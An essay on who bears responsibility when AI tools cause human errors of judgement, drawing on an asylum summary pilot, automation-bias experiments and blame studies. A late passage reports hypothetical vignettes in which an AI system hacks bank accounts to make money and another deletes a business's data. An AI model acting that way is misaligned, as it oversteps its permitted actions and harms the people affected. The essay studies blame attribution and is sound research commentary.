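# Who is responsible for preventing errors of judgement caused by AI tools: users, tool designers and deploying organisations

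## How an AI tool's mistake becomes a person's mistake

An AI-induced cognitive error is a wrong judgement that a person makes because of how an AI tool produced or presented its output, or how the person relied on it. For example, an accountant might book a payment under the wrong year because the software suggested that year, or a lawyer might miss a contract clause because an automated review did not mark it. In both cases the software failed, but a person made the wrong judgement, and people disagree about who should have prevented it.

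Three parties could prevent an AI tool's mistake from becoming a person's mistake. The user reads the output and forms a judgement or acts on it. The tool designer builds the model or the product around it. Often one company trains the model and another fits it into software for a hospital or a ministry. The deploying organisation is the employer, agency or firm that chooses the tool, sets the task and decides how much time users have to check the output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, similarly divide the causes of excessive reliance on automation into user, technical design and organisation, and treat each level as a place where someone can intervene.

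### From a missing fact to a refused claim

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has piloted a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. The tool uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. According to the ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers spend much of their time analysing transcripts, and the ministry wanted to speed up this work.

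Suppose an applicant describes two arrests in her interview. Police released her within hours of the first. After the second, they held her for three weeks and beat her, and her claim is based on that treatment. The AI tool's summary mentions only the first arrest.

Tool designers have the most control over the first step, when the tool produces this summary, because they choose the model, test it and write the prompt, the standing instructions on what a summary must contain. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group critical of the tool, points out that summarising always leaves things out. The prompt helps determine what is omitted. The group also reports that the Home Office refused a freedom-of-information request for the prompts. The ministry evidently holds them, so it is partly a designer as well as the deploying organisation.

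The tool then presents the summary as a tidy page, with nothing to show what was left out. The pilot version lacked source references, as the immigration-law news service EIN reported, so a caseworker could not jump from a sentence to the matching passage of the transcript, or notice that several pages of transcript had no matching sentence. The designer still has the most control, because it decides what appears on the screen. But the deploying organisation can step in before the user sees anything, as it did in the pilot. According to a minister's written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, technical specialists read every summary first and withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete.

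Next, the caseworker accepts the summary because it seems coherent, and doesn't open the transcript. The user has the most control over this step, though the employer sets the conditions they work under. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes a case by shortening the review of transcripts, and a caseworker who reads each transcript in full to check the summary loses that time again. In the pilot, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the information in the summaries. A caseworker with such doubts can find the missing arrest only if they have time to check the transcript.

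Finally, the caseworker refuses the claim, because one arrest lasting a few hours is weak evidence of danger. The deploying organisation has more say than the caseworker over whether a colleague checks the file against the transcript before the refusal letter goes out. In *Asylum*, a written answer to a question about keeping faulty summaries away from caseworkers, the minister Norris (2026) cited the "Human in the Loop" principle. Under this principle, the tool is an aid and decision makers cannot use it to decide a claim, but here the caseworker making the decision does not know about the second arrest.

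The applicant controls none of the four steps. She did not choose the tool or write its instructions, and she may not know that a summary exists. EIN reported on a legal opinion that the Home Office's use of such tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality law. This could let applicants challenge decisions, but only after a refusal. Others are in the same position wherever organisations trust a system's output over the person it concerns. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where faulty non-AI accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

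### Automation bias and reliance

The caseworker who left the transcript closed may have shown automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite that information. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The missed arrest is an error of omission. The caseworker would have made an error of commission by believing a summary that wrongly stated that police released the applicant the same day on both occasions.

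Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term "automation bias" applies only where contradicting evidence was within the user's reach. They call the bias weak when the user never consults that evidence and strong when the user sees it and follows the machine anyway. The caseworker who could have opened the transcript with one click but didn't shows the weak form. A caseworker who receives only the summary, with no transcript, makes the same wrong decision without showing automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload, so the term doesn't apply to a caseworker who had no reasonable chance to check. Attributing a bad decision to automation bias therefore assumes that the user had access to contradicting evidence and a reasonable chance to check it. The wider term "AI-induced cognitive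 error" covers all three caseworkers.

Overreliance is a behaviour, and automation bias is one tendency that leads to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines overreliance as accepting AI advice that is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting AI advice that is right. To avoid both, a user has to be able to tell good advice from bad. A user who approves everything from a very accurate tool will score well without that ability, but will also approve the tool's rare mistakes.

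### An engine fire and a table of emissions

In the classic demonstration, *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put crews through an engine shutdown in a flight simulator and compared two types of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots followed it. Among those with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

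Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) ties the 75% to crews with "auto-sensing equipment", meaning a checklist that detected the aircraft's state automatically. That fits Mosier and colleagues' explanation that when the checklist displays the engine's state, the crew has less reason to look at the engine's own instruments. They suspected that crews who ran through the steps from memory also looked less, so the problem was partly routine and not just the computer. The study showed that professionals could follow a machine despite contrary evidence on the panel in front of them. But it is more than thirty years old and concerns a checklist, so its percentages don't measure how often people follow a language model today.

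Pilots can also act on a false alert when they know they should check other signs. In a later simulation that Aviation Today describes, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after the alert system falsely reported a fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose one.

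For AI tools, Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure labelled as the AI's reading, which the participant had to mark correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written these figures by hand, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table, so they knew exactly where each error was.

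The researchers varied three things. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

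Bengio and colleagues report that participants who had to supply a figure rejected fewer suggestions. They let more wrong ones through but also wrongly overrode fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, a difference that disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical model. The extra work made people more willing to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. Whether that does harm depends on how often the tool is wrong and how serious a missed error would be.

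Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who thought well of AI overlooked more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct suggestions. These findings are correlational and come from the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey beforehand. The bonus made no meaningful difference, and neither did the opening run of three wrong suggestions, though it might have been expected to make participants more careful.

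Whether participants caught an error depended mostly on what kind it was. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of mistakes in applying the rules about which emissions to count, even though every screen had a summary of the rules at the bottom. A user can spot a swapped digit by looking carefully, but this helps much less with a misapplied rule that the user does not understand.

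### Errors that would have happened anyway

Beck and colleagues could not include a group that worked without suggestions, which they list as a limit of the study. Some participants would have misread the tables unaided, so it is unknown how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused. Dividing responsibility depends on knowing the cause. If the summary caused the wrongful refusal, a better summary would have prevented it. But if a tired caseworker would also have missed the second arrest in the full transcript, improving the tool's ordinary output would not have helped, and whoever sets the caseload or orders a second reading is responsible for the remedy.

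The engine-fire study allows a rough estimate of what share of the errors the automated checklist caused. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. If the groups were otherwise alike, about a third of the errors made with the automated checklist would have happened without it, and the checklist caused the other two-thirds.

In an experiment by Skitka, eighty students did simplified flying tasks, half of them with an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The students with the aid knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students using only the gauges missed 0.18. The aid therefore accounts for more than nine in ten of the aided students' omissions. On another six events, the aid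 gave a wrong directive, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Blind faith in the aid is a poor explanation, because the students believed it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for the others. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid worked and lost about six where it failed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only whether a person and a machine together do better than the person alone. The aid passes that test, and an organisation could reasonably adopt it. But the people a tool spares are usually not the people it harms. An applicant whose second arrest went missing does not benefit from the cases in which the summary caught something a tired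 reader would have missed.

For each decision, researchers record the user's answer before showing the AI's, so they can see whether the user switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a measure that counts a decision as overreliance only when the user starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. The method cannot measure reliance when the user and the AI agree from the start, so it does not attribute an error they share to either of them, even though the AI's agreement may have stopped the user from reconsidering.

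*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared the decisions of 51 people labelling medical images before and after they saw an AI's output. Seeing the output turned 184 wrong decisions into right ones and 59 right decisions into wrong ones, a ratio of roughly three to one. When the researchers rescored the work against an independent standard set by radiologists, keeping only the 27 unambiguous images, the AI had helped 61 decisions and harmed 40. A count of tool-caused errors is only as reliable as the reference answers used for scoring, and outside a laboratory these are often unavailable.

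The asylum pilot shows how hard the division is in practice. The Home Office reviewed case outcomes and, as EIN reported, found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. But specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the review does not show how often a caseworker would notice that a summary had left out an arrest. To find out, the Home Office would have to give caseworkers the faulty summaries, on claims that were not live, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had read only the transcripts.

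## What it means to be responsible, and how blame is misplaced

Such an experiment would show how many wrongful refusals the summaries caused, but not who was responsible for them, because being responsible can mean more than causing a harm. It can also mean having a duty to prevent the harm, having to answer for it, deserving blame or owing compensation. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in personnel selection, separates duty from answerability. A recruiter has the task of picking qualified people, and others can then require the recruiter to explain and justify the choice.

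We can add some invented facts to the case of the applicant whose second arrest was missing from the summary. The company that trained the language model tested it carefully and warned the ministry that its summaries sometimes omit events. A manager with a backlog to clear nevertheless ended the practice of having specialists check every summary, and set targets that left no time to read transcripts. The caseworker refused the claim, officials detained the applicant, and a court later ruled the detention unlawful.

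The company's model caused the harm, because the refusal would not have happened if the model had included the arrest. The caseworker had a duty to weigh the applicant's evidence. The minister has to answer for the refusal in Parliament, despite never having seen the file. The manager deserves the blame for removing the check that caught the dropped events, despite knowing about them. The Home Office owes the damages. Real cases are messier, and even here the manager's order was also a cause and the manager also had duties. The caseworker was responsible in the sense of having a duty, but on these facts does not deserve the blame.

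Feeling responsible is a separate matter. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea of a sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others. The research examined what makes drivers take back control from a self-driving system, and found that drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. Respondents said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over when something went wrong. An employer who gets users to agree that they are responsible may therefore change very little about how those users work.

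### Control and knowledge

Blame is the most demanding of the five senses of responsibility. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deserve praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that force or ignorance can make an act involuntary. Philosophers now usually state this as two conditions. The control condition requires that the person could have acted differently and that doing so could have prevented the harm. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. Compensation has less strict conditions. Many legal systems make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that anyone was careless.

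To have control over an AI tool's output, a user needs the authority and time to act on their own judgement, as well as a way to reject the output. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "double bind" in which an operator has a role to fulfil but lacks the authority to take the actions it requires. Lack of time has the same effect. A caseworker whose targets allow a few minutes per claim is permitted to read the transcript but has too little time to do so.

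Ignorance is harder to judge, because it excuses people only when it is not their own fault. The caseworker did not know about the second arrest, but that is a poor excuse if the transcript was easy to open and there was time to read it. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing", which means following the blame for a later mistake back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver who could no longer brake in time is still to blame, because they could have declined the drink. The same reasoning applies to a designer who never tested whether summaries leave things out, and to a manager who never asked whether they do.

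AI tools complicate the knowledge condition because they can hide the signs that would prompt a careful person to look further. When they do, whether the caseworker should have known depends partly on what other people had told her, such as how often summaries leave something out and what kinds of event they leave out.

### "The user made the final decision"

Many organisations defend an AI tool by pointing out that a person always has the last word. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

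1. The user made the final decision.
2. Whoever makes the final decision controls the outcome.
3. Whoever controls the outcome is responsible for it.
4. So the user is responsible.

The user usually does make the final decision in a procedural sense, but saying so may describe very little of how the decision was made. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that a person can keep the final say while the system redistributes their attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgement. The caseworker decided to refuse, but the designer's prompt had helped to select the facts on which that decision was based.

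The weakest step in the argument is the inference that whoever decides last controls the outcome. Douer and Meyer ask what responsibility a person has when all their information about an event comes from the system. That person can say yes or no but has no basis for choosing. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator were better placed because they had other instruments to check. Control depends on what the user could see and had time to look at, which can't be inferred from the order of the steps.

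Whether control over a decision makes someone responsible for it depends on which sense of "responsible" is meant. Someone who controls a decision normally has a duty to take care over it and has to answer for it afterwards. Whether they deserve blame also depends on what they knew or should have known, and the law determines whether they owe compensation.

Even if every premise is true, the argument does not rule out that others are responsible too. Organisations that use it to end an inquiry must also assume, falsely, that responsibility for the last step cancels responsibility for the earlier ones. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug without reading the label, the pharmacist who put the bottle in the wrong drawer is still responsible too.

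Some users do deserve blame. If a caseworker had the transcript, enough time and the authority to disagree, and saw the second arrest but followed the summary anyway, she deserves blame for the refusal because of her control and knowledge, not merely because she decided last.

### Measuring the user's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to put a number on how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. Their measure comes from information theory, which treats uncertainty as a quantity. The entropy H of a decision is the uncertainty about how it will turn out. For a decision Z with possible outcomes z, each with probability p(z), it is:

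H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A decision that goes either way equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. The human share is the fraction of this uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the machine's output, Y:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Suppose a tool recommends refusing half of all claims and granting the other half, and a caseworker follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind. She still refuses half the claims overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, her decision has a 90% chance of matching it and a 10% chance of going against it. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, which gives her a share of 47%. Her share would fall to about 8% if she followed 99 recommendations in 100, and to zero if she followed all of them.

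Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that picks out targets for an operator to approve, and calculated a rational operator's share of responsibility. The share depends mostly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from everything else. When the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator, on a standard scale of sensitivity, the operator's share falls below 20%. It rises again if the operator and designer disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has reason to discount the machine's advice. Requiring the operator to approve each attack can yield the same share as only letting the operator veto it. Meeting a rule that a human must be involved, in either way, doesn't guarantee that the human makes much difference.

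Real people don't behave quite like the rational operator. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), sixty students played factory inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen, with help from a red or green signal. The signal came from one of two systems, which classified 69% and 87% of items correctly. Half the students saw rectangles that were harder to tell apart, so that their own judgements would be less accurate.

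| Student | System | Share predicted for a rational user | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Behaviour was fairly close to the predictions except when a less accurate student worked with an accurate system. These students contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, which hurt their results. Student and system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. A larger human contribution therefore does not guarantee better decisions.

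The measure also gives odd results at the extremes. A caseworker who reversed every recommendation would score zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. One who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would score 100%. The score shows how far a decision varies independently of the recommendation, but not whether the caseworker used good judgement.

The measure also does not show why a person's share of responsibility is low. A caseworker who has no access to the transcript and one who never opens it can both score zero, though only the second has neglected a duty. Because the figure is an average over many decisions, it cannot be used to determine who caused a particular refusal. It separates the human's share from the machine's but does not divide the machine's share between the company that trained the model and the employer that set the workload. The calculations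 also assume that the person and the system perform consistently over time. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the measure, describes itself as an initial step towards applying it to real life. The measure is most useful as a warning before deployment. If a designer can predict that users will contribute almost nothing, the organisation should not count them as a safeguard.

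### When nobody seems to be to blame

If blame requires control and knowledge, there may be harms for which no one can be blamed. Andreas Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that the manufacturer or operator of a machine is traditionally responsible for what it does, which is fair because they can predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour in response to data its makers never saw, so neither they nor its operators can fully predict or control it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

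Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked who would be responsible for the war crime. The programmers may have warned that the system could make choices they did not foresee. The commander who sent the aircraft did not choose its target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

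Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that blame for the others is indirect and belongs to the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine to operate at an unacceptable level of risk. This sensibly relaxes the knowledge condition, because a designer only has to foresee that errors of some kind will occur, not predict each one. The Home Office could foresee from the faulty summaries in the asylum pilot that some future summaries would contain serious mistakes, and could decide what to do about it, even though nobody there could tell which summary would omit an arrest.

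For tools with a measured error rate, the critics have the better case. Matthias's argument is stronger where nobody could have anticipated the type of failure, even with thorough testing. The remaining dispute is partly about whether a harm with nobody to blame is a moral problem or an ordinary accident. The other senses of responsibility matter a great deal to the person harmed, because an organisation can owe them an explanation and compensation even when none of its staff deserves blame.

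In other cases people did meet the conditions for blame, but so many of them each contributed a little that outsiders can't tell who they were. Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person actually did, and blaming the government as a whole, because that lets each official off. Thompson instead held officials personally responsible to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and did not result from ignorance or compulsion. This applies the same test of control and knowledge to each official individually.

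*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) extended discussion of this problem to software. One of its main examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and a slow response to early reports all contributed, so no single person's mistake explained the injuries. Nissenbaum named three further obstacles to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. All three have counterparts in AI. For example, a supplier that says "language models sometimes make things up" is treating a known fault as inevitable.

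Thompson's approach works only if someone can reconstruct who knew what. In the asylum example, an investigator would need the company's warning and the manager's order in writing. Where such records are missing, or every individual has a decent excuse, one alternative is to hold the organisation itself responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this can be fair even when no member is fully to blame, because an organisation with settled procedures for forming judgements can respond to reasons in its own right. A ministry, for example, can change its checking procedure when no single caseworker can. The risk, as Thompson saw, is that individuals will hide behind the organisation.

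### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases where people hold the human operator of an automated system responsible for behaviour that the operator could barely influence. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a control-room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

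Blame can fall on the wrong person without anyone planning it. Douer and Meyer note that designers often keep people in a system to deal with unexpected events, including some that people may be unable to handle. When such an event occurs, the person is at the scene and had the formal power to act, whereas the designer decided to rely on them years earlier.

The term "moral crumple zone" is easy to overuse, because applying it to a case both describes the case and passes judgement on it. An operator who watched a film instead of the screen they were supposed to monitor had some control and gave it up. Anyone arguing that the blame was misplaced has to show that the operator had too little time or information, or that attention would inevitably have failed over a long shift. Even when it is fair to blame the operator, it is unjust to blame only the operator if the designer is also responsible.

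### Whom people blame in experiments

If Elish is right, people should blame a machine less when there is also a human to blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car with shared control had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much blame each driver deserved and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

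When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received far more blame, whether human or machine. But when both made a mistake, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the backup failing to step in, 786 Americans recruited online blamed humans more than machines, by about 17 points. The machine's blame score also depended on its partner. A machine driver scored 68 with a machine as backup but only 57 with a human as backup, although it behaved the same way in both cases.

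Awad and colleagues warned that juries might let manufacturers off lightly, leaving them with too little pressure to improve their designs. But the effect varied widely. It was about 17 points again in a second study, under 4 in one where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, and about 11 when participants read a realistic newspaper article. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who also read an article, it was only 2.6 points. The effect was in the same direction each time, but 2.6 points gives little reason to expect lenient juries.

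Other studies suggest that the human's assigned role matters more than a general preference for blaming humans. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and put more responsibility on the other parties connected with the AI when it was fully autonomous. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes with a single driver, human or machine, and blamed machine drivers more than human ones. On this evidence, giving a person the job of watching a machine leads others to blame that person more. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that this happens even when the driver could not reasonably have avoided the crash.

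People also consider who chose the harmful act when they assign blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 participants about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants gave the AI 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. In a later study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 87 and the AI 47, although the AI still carried out the theft.

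Users of decision aids more often have to decide whether to disagree with one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, what the AI found and whether the participant learned the AI's error rate.

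In every version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story included no AI, and half did when the AI had missed the bleed too. When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient.

The harsher judgement may be reasonable, because a warning changes what a radiologist should have known, and someone who overrides one needs a reason. But the value of a warning depends on how often the AI's warnings are false, and jurors who don't know the false alarm rate are likely to give the warning too much weight. Error rates did affect participants' judgements. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

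Working practices also affected how people assigned blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, 53% did. The patient was no better off in the second case, but the radiologist had formed an independent opinion first. It is unknown whether two readings would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

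The same pattern appears in decisions about treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. On a seven-point scale, the Americans gave accepting it an average of 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice were rated about equally reasonable.

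In these experiments, a doctor who turned out to be wrong was never much worse off for having followed the AI, and was sometimes clearly better off. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, worries that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI even when they have good grounds, and leads to unnecessary scans and tests. Blaming users for overriding a tool could therefore encourage them to rely on it too much, which other people also blame them for. All this evidence comes from short written cases, without lawyers or jury deliberations, so the percentages do not predict verdicts.

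### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

Some studies make participants divide a fixed amount of fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 mock jurors stories in which generative AI contributed to a harm, such as an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. They then learned that the AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the 100% again without it.

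About 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one story. When the AI could no longer be blamed, its share should have gone to the company if participants had regarded it as the company's product or employee. But in 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim. One participant had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. By a stricter count, which allows for everyone's share growing in proportion, fault shifted to users or victims in 26 of 95 cases.

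Although the victims in these stories had done nothing new between the first question and the second, their shares rose, partly because the total had to stay at 100%. When researchers let people rate each party separately, the total isn't fixed. In Awad and colleagues' representative sample, both drivers averaged more than 65 points out of 100. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, the human's responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale as the AI's role in a legal decision grew, while the AI's rating rose by more, from 1.99 to 4.76. People partly trade one party's responsibility off against the other's, but they don't treat the total as fixed.

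Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, criticised the picture of responsibility as a bucket from which less remains for others once one person has taken some out. Blame concerns the difference between what someone did and what they should have done, and another person's failure does not reduce that difference.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives an example from the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors identify partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. A model might put the chance that a borderline cell is a plasma cell at 52%, while the screen shows only the label "plasma cell". If such labels push the count over the diagnostic threshold, a patient could start chemotherapy without needing it. Gitau asks whether the clinician is responsible for accepting the result without proper scrutiny, the developer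 for an overconfident model, or the hospital for using the system without adequate safeguards. All three can be responsible. A pathologist with time to look at the cells should have done so even if the screen was badly designed, and the developer should have shown the model's uncertainty even if most pathologists would have looked.

One party's conduct can still affect how much blame another deserves, but only by changing what the other could do or know. If the designer hides the model's uncertainty, a pathologist has less reason to re-examine a slide, and her mistake becomes easier to excuse. If the hospital gives her thirty seconds per slide, she may not be to blame at all. Users' conduct rarely excuses designers in the same way. A user's duty to check does not excuse an avoidable design fault, because the designer can foresee that some users won't check.

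Compensation is different, because the patient's loss has a definite size and she should not recover it twice. Even so, the law does not always divide the compensation among the parties at fault. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of those parties, even one whose share of the fault is very small. Each party owes the patient the whole sum until someone has paid it.

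## What can fairly be asked of the user

Users still have a duty to check a tool's output when its designer has failed, but how much they should check is an open question. There are good reasons to ask a lot of users, though these reasons assume that people can stay alert to a tool's mistakes once told to. Researchers have tested that assumption many times.

### The case for user responsibility

Of the three parties, only the user sees the particular case. A designer can know that some summaries will leave out an event, but a caseworker has this applicant's summary on her screen and may be able to open the transcript with one click. The designer of a general-purpose chatbot knows even less, because the same paragraph could end up in a school essay or a court filing.

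Many users are professionals whose duty to verify predates AI tools. A lawyer who signs a brief answers for it even if a trainee drafted it, and a senior doctor answers for acting on a junior's reading of a scan. Clients and patients pay for that judgement. A professional who saves time by not checking a tool's output is charging them for work that nobody did, and can't fairly blame the tool for its mistakes.

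Shifting blame away from users could also make them careless. If someone else bears the consequences of every mistake, a user who skips the check saves time and loses nothing, a problem economists call moral hazard. Users may also become careless without weighing this up. *Check the box!* traces automation bias partly to diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task with co-workers feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave part of it to them, as they also do with an automatic system. Telling users that the designer will answer for errors could therefore lead to more errors.

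### Whether accountability makes people check

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants work with a fallible automated aid and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) contrasts this result with evidence that knowing more about AI does not reliably help. In a study of clinical decision support that the commentary cites, people with moderate knowledge of AI were more over-reliant than novices or experts.

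The effect of accountability depends on what people must answer for. An employer who judges staff only by how many cases they close is holding them accountable for speed, and has no reason to expect more careful checking.

Professional pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights of highly automated aircraft in 1998. Making them accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had also found the benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable. The feeling may not be the cause, since a careful pilot is likely both to check and to report feeling responsible. Pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter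 can add little. In that case, reminding professionals of their duty will achieve less than a study of people with nothing at stake would suggest.

A lack of accountability may explain some of the worst laboratory results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies that found automation bias gave tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend to paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. Studies that gave specialists a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none. A doctor in her own clinic may therefore be a better check on a tool than these experiments imply.

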